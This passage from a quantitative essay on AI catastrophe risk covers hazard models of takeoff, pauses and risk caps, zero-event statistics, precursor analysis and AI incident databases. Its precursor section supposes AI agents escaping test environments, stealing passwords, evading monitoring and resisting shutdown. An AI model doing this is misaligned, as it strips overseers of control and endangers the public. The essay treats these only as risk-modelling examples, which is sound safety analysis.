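A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which is a constant rate of 0.077 a month if spread evenly over 18 months. Gan's equations distribute the same total very differently over time.

| Month | Rising rate, per month | Risk so far, rising rate | Risk so far, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.010 | 4% | 37% |
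| 12 | 0.035 | 15% | 60% |
| 15.1 | 0.107 | 29% | 69% |
| 17 | 0.37 | 52% | 73% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 75% | 75% |

The rising rate stays below the constant one until about month 14.3. Three quarters of the rising rate's cumulative hazard comes after month 15.1, when capability passes 0.5. A company that reaches that month without a catastrophe faces a 65 percent risk of one before the end of takeoff, compared with 20 percent under the constant rate. In the last month alone, the risk is 48 percent under the rising rate and 7 percent under the constant one.

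### Early and late pauses

Suppose the company stops advancing capability for the first 12 months, continues its usual safety research, and then follows its original path at the original pace. Only state hazard applies during the pause. It starts at 0.00235 a month, shrinks as knowledge grows, and adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard over the year.

Meanwhile, S grows by 12 × 0.086, or 1.03. This extra knowledge multiplies all later hazard by exp(-1.03), or 0.356, which cuts it from 1.386 to 0.493. Total hazard is now 0.511, a 40 percent risk. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to that 40 percent target, so the calculation shows how an early pause could help but isn't independent evidence that it would help this much.

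The same equations give very different results if the company pauses later.

| Start of 12-month pause | Hazard before | Hazard during | Hazard after | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | | | | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| Month 12 | 0.158 | 0.132 | 0.437 | 52% |
| Month 15.1 | 0.347 | 0.399 | 0.370 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.726 | 1.367 | 0.235 | 90% |

A pause at month 17 holds the company at a level where merely operating its models carries a hazard of 0.18 a month. There is also less danger ahead for the new knowledge to reduce, because more than half of the original hazard has already passed. Gan expresses the trade-off as a value for each extra month:

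hazard saved = m × A - w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start, mA - w is 0.086 × 1.386 - 0.00235, or 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9, when pausing stops being worthwhile. If the company moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. A pause at the start with compute moved in this way would cut the total risk to 15 percent.

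The calculation assumes that the company resumes at its old pace, but its compute would keep growing during the pause, so it could pass through the later levels faster. That faster passage can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. With hazards rescaled to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, Gan finds that a pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard and removes 0.201 afterward, which lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises more than proportionally, as when Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ exceeds 1, an early pause could also raise the risk.

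The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late. It argues that haste is most dangerous then, and that time is more valuable then because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Gan tested this argument with 12-month pauses that put the freed compute into safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, pausing at the start is still best. If half of early knowledge stops applying to later models, the best time to start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. Under both assumptions, it moves to month 9.2, where a pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45.

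The case for waiting depends on how much better AI gets at safety research and how quickly earlier findings go out of date. The threefold improvement is a guess, and a larger improvement would favour a later pause. Waiting is also difficult in practice, because a company that plans to pause just before the most dangerous stage has to recognise that stage when capability is rising fastest.

### Safety research without a pause

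Safety knowledge can also grow faster without delaying any capability if the company takes compute from its customers. In Gan's paper on compute, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, about two months' worth. The company spends the freed compute on safety, with more of the effort early on, and the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent.

Competition may reduce the gains from safety work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three companies that choose how much compute to put into capability research while competing for a commercial prize. Requiring each company to use 25 percent of its compute for safety lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

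A shared limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits, would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. It would also leave only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research, which companies seem unlikely to accept. If the limit can delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent. Gan fitted the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose the assumed 50 percent share, so these results illustrate the incentive without measuring it. They suggest that a modeller shouldn't treat the pace of capability as fixed when testing a safety policy.

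### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term policy is to cap the risk itself, for example at 1 percent per company per month. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk a company would incur over a set upcoming period. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap. A company could then advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, or use a safer but less efficient design to stay within the cap.

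The 1 percent figure is an average. A 40 percent total risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.511, which, divided by 18 months and three companies, gives 0.0095, or roughly 1 percent per company per month. Using 30 months instead, to allow for a year of delay, gives 0.57 percent. The proposal compares its figure with aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for an event that would be far worse than a plane crash.

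A monthly rate that averages 1 percent can end much higher. A path with the shape of Gan's full-speed curve but a total risk of 40 percent averages 0.95 percent per company per month, but its rate starts at 0.06 percent and ends near 15 percent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the maximum monthly threshold would be higher than the average, because early takeoff may be less risky. A maximum of 1 percent would be a much stricter policy than the 40 percent total implies.

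Gan caps the hazard rate at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. A company that slows just enough to stay within the cap, and puts the freed compute into safety, finishes exactly 12 months late. Full-speed development exceeds the cap from month 13.1.

A monthly cap limits total risk only loosely, because the total also depends on how long takeoff lasts. A rate held at the limit of 0.0492 for 30 months gives a 77 percent risk, slightly more than with no cap. In the simulation, a company that slows just enough to obey the cap isn't always at the limit, and its total risk is 64.5 percent. A company that obeys the same cap by starting with a year of safety research has a 2 percent risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the fitted model, and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, slowing to obey the cap raises the risk to 95 percent, because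 the company spends years at dangerous levels. Gan points out that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

A cap in one country can also increase danger elsewhere. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. The cap reduces the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader mainly in late takeoff, when hazard is high, which gives the rival's unrestricted systems time to reach similar capability.

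All of this assumes that someone can measure the hazard. The AI Futures Project admits that assessors' judgments would be subjective and that companies would press them to report low risk. The event is also hard to define, because AI might gain power in many small steps. The group gives mass deaths as an example of a late threshold. Long before that point, a chief executive may lose the ability to switch off the company's own data centre. A late definition could delay the alarm until governments could no longer intervene.

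### Keeping a cap and a deadline together

Governments may want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a cap and that development will not fall too far behind a rival's. Gan derives a condition that any such pair of promises must meet.

The most capable model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month before any protection, about 57 times the cap of 0.0492. Safety knowledge must therefore reach at least ln(2.82 / 0.0492), or 4.05, by the end of takeoff, which is equivalent to halving the hazard about 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, knowledge grows by 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236 a month, so reaching that level takes at least 17.2 months.

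Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Since 17.2 / 30 is 0.57, no policy can keep both promises if the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times its fitted value. At half the fitted value, for example, the minimum rises from 17.2 months to more than 34.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because it ignores step hazard and a company that put all its compute into safety research would never develop the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would definitely work. In that policy, the company works only on safety for the first 12 months, while its compute quadruples. It can then reproduce the original capability path with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for more safety research. The company keeps both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and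 0.69, it is unclear whether any policy would keep both.

Under this policy, customers would receive nothing until takeoff ended at month 30, and they would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The policy also relies on early findings protecting later models. If half of that knowledge became useless over the takeoff period, productivity would have to be at least 1.07 times the fitted value. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so a government cannot tell which side of these thresholds it is on.

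### Changing the assumptions

Gan did not estimate any of the parameters from past catastrophes, and describes the numbers as consequences of the judgments made in the example. Readers can still find out which results depend on which judgments.

The full-speed rate rises about 255-fold because capability advances 28 times faster at the end than at the start, and each unit of capability carries nine times as much hazard. The ninefold increase comes from the assumption that three quarters of the hazard lies in the upper half of the capability range. Without that assumption, each unit of capability would carry the same hazard, and the final rate would be 0.48 a month instead of 1.20, but half of the total hazard would still fall after month 15.1. The late concentration of risk is therefore fairly robust to dropping the assumption, if AI research accelerates as described. If each unit carried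 the same hazard and capability also advanced at an even pace, the rate would be constant at 0.077 a month.

The assumption about when the danger ends matters even more. Gan counts hazard only until takeoff is complete, reasoning that a highly capable AI still under control could help align its successors. Just before that point, state hazard alone is 0.60 a month. If it persisted after takeoff and fell only at the usual rate from safety research, it would add 0.60 / 0.086, or about 7, to cumulative hazard. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would drop from 25 percent to about 0.02 percent. Even if only 6.7 percent of the final state hazard persisted, total risk would rise from 75 to 84 percent.

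When Gan reran the model with continuing danger, he rescaled the hazards to keep the total risk at 75 percent, so the reruns compare policies but don't show how much continuing danger would raise the total. An early pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by about 55 percentage points whether or not all of the final state hazard continues. The benefit of the cap rises from 10.5 points to 52.3 if all of it continues, because knowledge gained late in takeoff then protects a long period afterward.

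The assumption about when the danger ends matters even more with two countries. In Gan's paper on agreements, a joint 24-month pause leaves a global risk of 7 percent if the danger ends for both countries when the first completes takeoff. The risk is 79 percent if each country's systems remain dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff.

The 75 percent starting point is also high. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the model at full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent leaves the two productivity thresholds at 0.57 and 0.69. They don't depend on the overall level of risk because Gan's method scales the cap in proportion to the hazard. The combined cap for the three companies does change, falling to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 a month respectively.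 If the original cap of 0.0492 were kept at a total risk of 5 percent, it would never require anyone to slow down, because even the final full-speed rate would be 0.044 a month.

A 36-month takeoff period changes more of the results. The cap tightens to 0.0358 a month, and the two productivity thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, because there is more time to learn. Customers now lose 43 percent of five-year services under the year of safety research followed by a replay of the original path, since they receive nothing for 48 of the 60 months. Pausing at the start is still best if early knowledge keeps its value. If half of it is lost, the best time to start the pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. Only one headline comparison reverses. With safety research half as productive as fitted, slowing to obey the cap now lowers the risk by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 6.6.

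Gan calls 36 months a slow case, but the AI Futures Project's published forecasts allow for much slower ones. Their medians for this period range from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

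## What a record without a catastrophe can show

No AI catastrophe has been recorded, which is why Gan had to rely on judgments. The record is still some evidence against a very high hazard rate, which would probably have produced a catastrophe by now. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how the rate varied over the years without a catastrophe.

### Bounds and estimates at a constant rate

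*Dark Speculation* (2025), which presents a method for analysing the risks of frontier AI, estimates the frequency of catastrophes by dividing their number by the length of the period, and deliberately ignores slow changes in risk. The count can include catastrophes that analysts imagine as well as ones they observe. No AI catastrophe has been observed, so counting only observed ones gives an estimate of zero, whatever the length of the period. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes, in discussing machine parts that have never failed, that an estimate of zero is inadequate for anyone who wants to be cautious.

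Surgeons face a similar problem when none of their patients has yet had a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three: after n patients without the complication, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is 3/n, provided n is above 30. A similar rule applies to a hazard rate. At a constant rate λ, the chance of T years without a catastrophe is exp(-λT), which is 5 percent when λT is ln 20, or about 3. The upper 95 percent limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T, because any higher rate would give less than a 5 percent chance of T years without a catastrophe. The limit is 0.75 a year after four such years and 0.375 after eight.

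This limit is a worst case. Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after no events in n trials (*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*), which is 7.5 times smaller than the limit. For eight years without an event, their formula gives 0.05 a year.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed another estimate, the rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of catastrophe, and initially assumes that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without a catastrophe, the rule puts the probability of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is 17 percent after four years and 10 percent after eight. A different starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 10 and 5.6 percent. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model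 lens* (2026) criticises both estimates for not properly reflecting the uncertainty about the underlying probability. Both methods also start from an absurd 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in the first year.

A modeller can avoid this by starting from a considered belief about the rate. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(*a*-1) × exp(-*b*λ) and whose mean is *a*/*b*. It carries about as much information as having seen *a* catastrophes in *b* years, where *a* can be a fraction. Multiplying the density by exp(-λ*T*), the chance of *T* years without a catastrophe, changes *b* to *b* + *T* and leaves *a* unchanged, so the new mean is *a*/(*b* + *T*).

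| Starting belief equivalent to | Mean at the start | After 4 quiet years | After 8 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 catastrophe in 100 years | 1% a year | 0.96% | 0.93% |
| 0.1 catastrophes in 10 years | 1% a year | 0.71% | 0.56% |
| 0.01 catastrophes in 1 year | 1% a year | 0.20% | 0.11% |

The belief in the last row is that the rate is probably close to zero but might be very high. A few years without a catastrophe are enough to rule out most of the high values, but they barely change the belief in the first row.

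In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) use the example of a dye for medical scans to show how much the starting belief matters. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given a new one had none. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8 percent, twelve times the old one's. A starting belief based on the old dye gives an estimate of 0.022 percent and an upper limit of 0.11 percent. Radiologists could base their starting belief on the old dye, but for AI it has to come from the same disputed opinions as the forecasts.

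A high limit is not always the cautious choice, either. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3 percent using the mean of an updated belief. Similarly, an analyst who treats the upper limit as today's actual hazard could make the danger added by a new AI system look small by comparison.

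### If the rate has been rising

The rule of three, Laplace's rule and the gamma update all assume that the rate was the same in every quiet year. Suppose instead that it has been doubling every D years. If today's rate is λ, the rate s years ago was λ × 2^(-s/D), and adding this up over T quiet years gives

H = λ × D × [1 - 2^(-T/D)] / ln 2

As before, a cumulative hazard of 3 leaves a 5 percent chance of a quiet record, so the upper 95 percent limit on today's rate is

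λ = 3 ln 2 / [D × (1 - 2^(-T/D))]

| Quiet years | Limit, constant rate | Limit, doubling every 2 years | Limit, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 a year | 1.39 a year | 2.22 a year |
| 8 | 0.375 a year | 1.11 a year | 2.09 a year |
| 70 | 0.043 a year | 1.04 a year | 2.08 a year |

If the rate is constant, extending a quiet record from four years to eight cuts the limit in half. If the rate doubles every year, the same extension lowers the limit only from 2.22 to 2.09, and no record, however long, can lower it below 2.08. In an endless record, half of the cumulative hazard falls in the last doubling period and another quarter in the one before, so most of the information comes from those two periods. An endless quiet record therefore limits today's rate only as much as a quiet record of length D / ln 2, or 1.44 doubling periods, would if the rate were constant.

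AI as a field is roughly seventy years old. A modeller who assumes a constant hazard rate can make AI look much safer by counting from the 1950s, when no program could have taken control of anything. The starting date hardly matters if the rate is assumed to double at regular intervals.

The risk ahead is higher than the limit on today's rate suggests, because the total hazard over the next doubling period equals the total over an infinitely long past. If today's rate is at the limit of 2.09 a year and still doubles annually, the chance of a catastrophe within the next year is 95 percent. Eight years without a catastrophe don't make a risk this high likely, but they can't exclude it by the usual 95 percent standard.

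The estimated risk can rise even over years without a catastrophe. Suppose that eight years ago someone held the belief in the middle row of the earlier table, with a mean of 1 percent a year, and that the rate has doubled every year since. Eight years without a catastrophe lower the estimate of the starting rate from 1 percent to 0.026 percent, but the rate is now 256 times higher than it was at the start, so the estimate for today is 6.8 percent. If the rate had stayed constant, the estimate would now be 0.56 percent.

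A record without a catastrophe does little to distinguish a constant hazard rate from one that doubles annually, unless today's rate is high. If today's rate is 0.01 a year, the chance of eight years without a catastrophe is 92 percent under the constant rate and 99 percent under the doubling rate. If it is 0.5 a year, the chances are 2 and 49 percent, so eight such years would favour the doubling rate.

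### Humanity's longer record

For dangers that have been present throughout human history, the record is much longer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) limits the rate of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones, using the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the rate is constant, survival for this long is a tenth as probable at 1 in 87,000 a year as at a negligible rate, and a millionth as probable at 1 in 14,000. The paper therefore concludes that the true rate is likely to be below the first figure and almost certain to be below the second. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000. Extinction rates for other mammals are consistent with these limits.

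If the rate has varied, the method limits only its average, and recent changes barely affect an average over 200,000 years. A hazard of 10 percent a year that began four years ago would add 0.4 to the cumulative hazard. Averaged over 200,000 years, that is 1 in 500,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 87,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore restrict the bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, which excludes new technologies. They use nuclear weapons to show how far a new risk could exceed the bound. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the looser limit of 1 in 14,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise cite the 1 in 870,000 figure only for natural risks.

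### Whether survivors can learn from survival

Some researchers doubt that even a long record of survival shows much, because people could not have found themselves in a world where everyone had died. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that observed frequencies systematically underestimate catastrophes that destroy their observers. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 such worlds, 50 have an eruption, and humanity survives in 5 of those. Only 5 of the 55 worlds that are still inhabited have an eruption in their past, so survivors see a frequency of 1 in 11, when the true chance is 5.5 times higher. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure this bias and treats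 inferences from the past as unreliable when it exceeds 1.

If an event always kills everyone, no observer will find one in their past, however often it happens. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, therefore look for evidence other than survival. If planet-sterilising catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours, before one struck. They use data on when planets form to conclude that such catastrophes hit a habitable planet at most about once every billion years.

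Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the shadow argument ignores survival as evidence. Suppose people have lived through 22 periods and find two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. If the true chance were 1 in 2 per period, they would have been extremely unlikely to survive, so survival alone favours 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by about 79,000 to 1. Given that they survived, finding as many as two eruptions favours 1 in 2 by about 15 to 1, and the shadow argument uses only this second comparison. Together, the two favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1.

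Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's record but whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. She can use the observed frequency without correcting it. A human with the same record has no other relevant evidence, so he should reach the same estimate, even though he couldn't have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas concedes that one step is open to dispute. When an event affects how many people ever exist, theories differ on whether learning which person one is should change one's estimate of the event's probability.

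Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this worry by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits on the extinction rate loosen by less than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. That is because under a high extinction rate, the few lineages that passed the step would have done so early and would have a short record behind them. The 200,000-year record becomes uninformative only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of about that length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe. Thomas considers even the small corrections unnecessary, since the long wait for observers is itself evidence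 of a low extinction rate.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute makes little difference for AI. People might survive a permanent loss of control of AI and record it, so the shadow would apply only to catastrophes that left no survivors. And if the hazard has been doubling, a record without a catastrophe is such weak evidence that discarding it would change few conclusions.

### Precursors and escalation

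Engineers who can't count accidents count precursors instead. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this. Nuclear plants have to report certain operating events, and analysts review each one for its relevance to safety. They estimate the chance that it would lead to damage to the reactor core, and select those above one in a million for further study. Such estimates can come from a probabilistic risk analysis, which divides a plant into its parts and identifies the sequences of failures that end in an accident. The catastrophe rate is then

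catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor escalates

The accident rate is the yearly number of each kind of precursor times its chance of escalating, summed over all kinds. If plants had five precursors a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating, the rate would be 0.005 a year. This estimate doesn't require any accident to have happened.

Precursors can also reveal how an accident will happen. About eighteen months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio temporarily misread the signals from a stuck relief valve. They stopped the sequence in time but did not share what they learned outside the plant. A stuck valve and the confusion it caused later contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

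A contained failure is ambiguous evidence, because something went wrong but the remaining safeguards worked. NASA had photographs of 79 space shuttle missions, and on 65 of them foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle. As the strikes kept causing no harm, engineers and managers came to see them as unlikely to endanger a flight or as an acceptable risk. In 2003 a strike pierced *Columbia*'s heat protection, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. By the rule of three, about 65 harmless strikes are compatible with an almost 5 percent chance that any one strike will escalate.

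For AI, a precursor might be an agent that escapes its test environment before its developers shut it down. Suppose 20 such escapes happen every year, and the chance that any given escape escalates starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles annually as the agents become more capable.

| Year | Precursors | Chance that each escalates | Catastrophe rate | Chance of no catastrophe by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
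| 1 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.002 a year | 99.8% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.08% | 0.016 a year | 97% |
| 6 | 20 | 0.32% | 0.064 a year | 88% |
| 8 | 20 | 1.28% | 0.256 a year | 60% |
| 9 | 20 | 2.56% | 0.512 a year | 36% |

Anyone who tracked only the number of escapes would see no change over nine years while the catastrophe rate rose 256-fold. Better safeguards against minor failures could even reduce the number of escapes. If escapes had halved over the same period, the catastrophe rate would still have risen 128-fold.

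After eight years, the observer has 160 precursors and, more likely than not, no catastrophe. With complete reporting, which is rare in real incident data, 160 precursors are enough to estimate the precursor rate to within about 16 percent. If there has been no catastrophe, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/160, or 1.9 percent, on the average chance that a precursor escalates. Multiplying by 20 precursors a year gives a limit of 0.375 catastrophes a year, the same as the limit from eight years without a catastrophe and no precursor data. The true rate in year 9 is above this limit. Counting contained failures therefore does not tighten the limit on the catastrophe rate unless there is separate evidence about how likely they are to escalate.

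At a nuclear plant, that evidence comes from knowing which barriers remain and how often each one fails. Suppose that an escaped AI agent would still have to steal passwords, evade monitoring and resist a shutdown, and that each step has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If the three are independent, the chance of escalation is 1 in 1,000. But an agent that can steal the passwords may also be good at the other two steps. If each of those then has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of escalation is 2.5 percent, which is 25 times as high. The National Academy of Engineering recommends checking such assumptions against precursor data, because failures that tend to occur together will appear together in the data more often than they would if they were independent. It also warns that precisely defining which events to report as precursors may be impossible for a new technology or one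 without a quantitative risk analysis.

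## Turning incident reports into comparable rates

The precursor method starts from a count of incidents, and most public counts of AI incidents come from news stories and social media posts. The AI Incident Database indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, searches X for cases of AI systems disobeying or deceiving their users. A rising total in any of them may have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

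Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that such counts mix the danger per unit of use, the amount of use (the exposure), and the chance that someone notices and reports an incident. The count is roughly the product of these quantities:

reported incidents = incidents per unit of exposure × exposure × chance of a report

Suppose AI agents work 10 million hours a month and fail once in every 10,000 hours, and one failure in 20 is reported publicly. That makes 1,000 failures and 50 reports a month. If the hours double and one failure in 10 is reported, monthly reports rise to 200 although the failure rate hasn't changed. If the failure rate had halved, reports would still have doubled to 100.

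A hazard model needs only the number of incidents per unit of exposure. To calculate this rate, an analyst has to choose one definition of an incident, remove duplicates, allow for late reports, divide by exposure and adjust for media attention.

### One definition and one entry per event

The databases count different things. The OECD monitor distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. It files the development of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard. The monitor lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database had only reached number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Entries within one database can also cover very different numbers of cases. The Loss of Control Observatory found more than 300 cases in July 2026, and the OECD monitor filed them as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety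 Concerns* (2026).

Narrow categories can be loosely defined too. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, of which three were rated "substantial" on a severity scale designed to measure effects on national security. One of these was a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, but another involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and the third was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. No incident had the top rating, "severe", although people died in crashes in 2016 and 2018.

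A definition of a precursor to loss of control would have to specify what the system did, what it had permission to do and whether people stopped it. If the definition changes, someone has to classify the old reports again. Language models make this practical, but their classifications need checking. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents, too few to show how often the models misclassify rare, serious events.

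Duplicates are a large problem because the press covers some events far more than others. The 75 self-driving incidents produced 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each, so a count of articles would mainly measure news interest. Grouping the articles by event solves this but can introduce other errors. For example, if two people lose files to the same coding agent in the same month, software that looks for similar descriptions may count them as one incident. Such mistakes probably become more common as incidents do, which would hide some of the growth in incidents.

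### Late reports

An incident can enter a database long after it happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup lists 108 for the next quarter, and the August 2026 roundup lists 148 for May to July 2026. The number of new entries per quarter therefore rose by almost half in nine months, but some of the latest entries concern events from 2021 or earlier, and fifteen concern Kosovo, where fake election videos led Atherton to search back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

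Sorting incidents by the date they happened removes this problem, but it makes the newest months look too safe because many recent incidents have not yet been reported in the press. The usual correction, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, is to divide each month's count by the fraction of its incidents expected to have been reported by now. If, based on past delays, we expect 40 percent to have been reported, a count of 6 becomes an estimate of 15.

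Delays vary greatly by subject. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while half of deepfake incidents since 2021 surfaced within a day and 97.7 percent within four months. For deepfakes, the correction multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five. At that multiple, one extra news story adds five incidents to the estimate. This makes the estimate least reliable for the most recent month, which matters most to anyone looking for a warning. The method also assumes that delays stay the same. If journalists start reporting incidents more quickly, the method will overestimate the number of incidents in recent months.

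The choice of date can reverse a trend. The self-driving incidents increase over time when counted by the date they happened, but decline when counted by the date the reports appeared.

### Self-driving cars and the exposure they require

Dividing by exposure is easiest for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports to test how well incident counts based on press coverage track the actual number of collisions.

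The press-based record and the mandatory one were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Shifting the press record to allow for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The press record had at most four incidents a month, while the mandatory one had up to 22 collisions. The paper gives the overlap between the records as 85 months, but the dates it states, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

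Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and trend of incidents. The two records agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was

κ = (0.153 - 0.097) / (1 - 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was unavoidable because 54 percent of months had no incidents in the press-based record, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the mandatory record.

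The press record also missed three of the five change points (lasting changes in the level of a series) that an algorithm found in the collision reports. It showed only those in February 2021 and November 2024. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 because of the pedestrian-dragging accident, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But incidents in the press record rose slightly over the following six months as coverage of the company surged.

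These results are a strong reason not to use press counts in place of collision counts. They are weaker evidence about reporting bias alone, because the two records also cover different events. The mandatory record contains minor bumps in California, while the press-based record includes incidents from elsewhere and some involving Tesla's driver assistance, which a human supervises. There are also so few press incidents a month that chance would weaken the correlation even if journalists covered a constant share of collisions.

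From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the press-based record had 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Raw counts were flat, with a slope of -0.007 incidents a month, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the observed counts reflected growing deployment rather than increasing danger.

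That could be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). With a constant true rate, a slope at least this steep would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. A fall of that size, about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years, would be large in practice, so the data can't rule out either a major improvement or none. Whether raw counts were flat also depends on the period and method. Over the full record from 2014 to 2025, a straight-line fit shows no significant trend, but a model designed for counts shows them growing by 44 percent every 37 months (p = 0.007).

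The rate also combines incidents from several regions with miles from California alone. Growth in Texas or Arizona could therefore add incidents without adding miles. Dividing California's collisions by California's miles would avoid this.

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts use their knowledge of the industry to interpret press reports. To demonstrate this, they excluded the Tesla incidents and read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. They identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main turning points, and note that two of these match important shifts in the collision data. But they had already seen the collision data, so this was not a blind test. Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which leaves miles driven as the main influence on incidents. Modellers can't make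 that assumption if they are trying to find out whether the danger per unit of exposure is rising.

### Deepfakes and media attention

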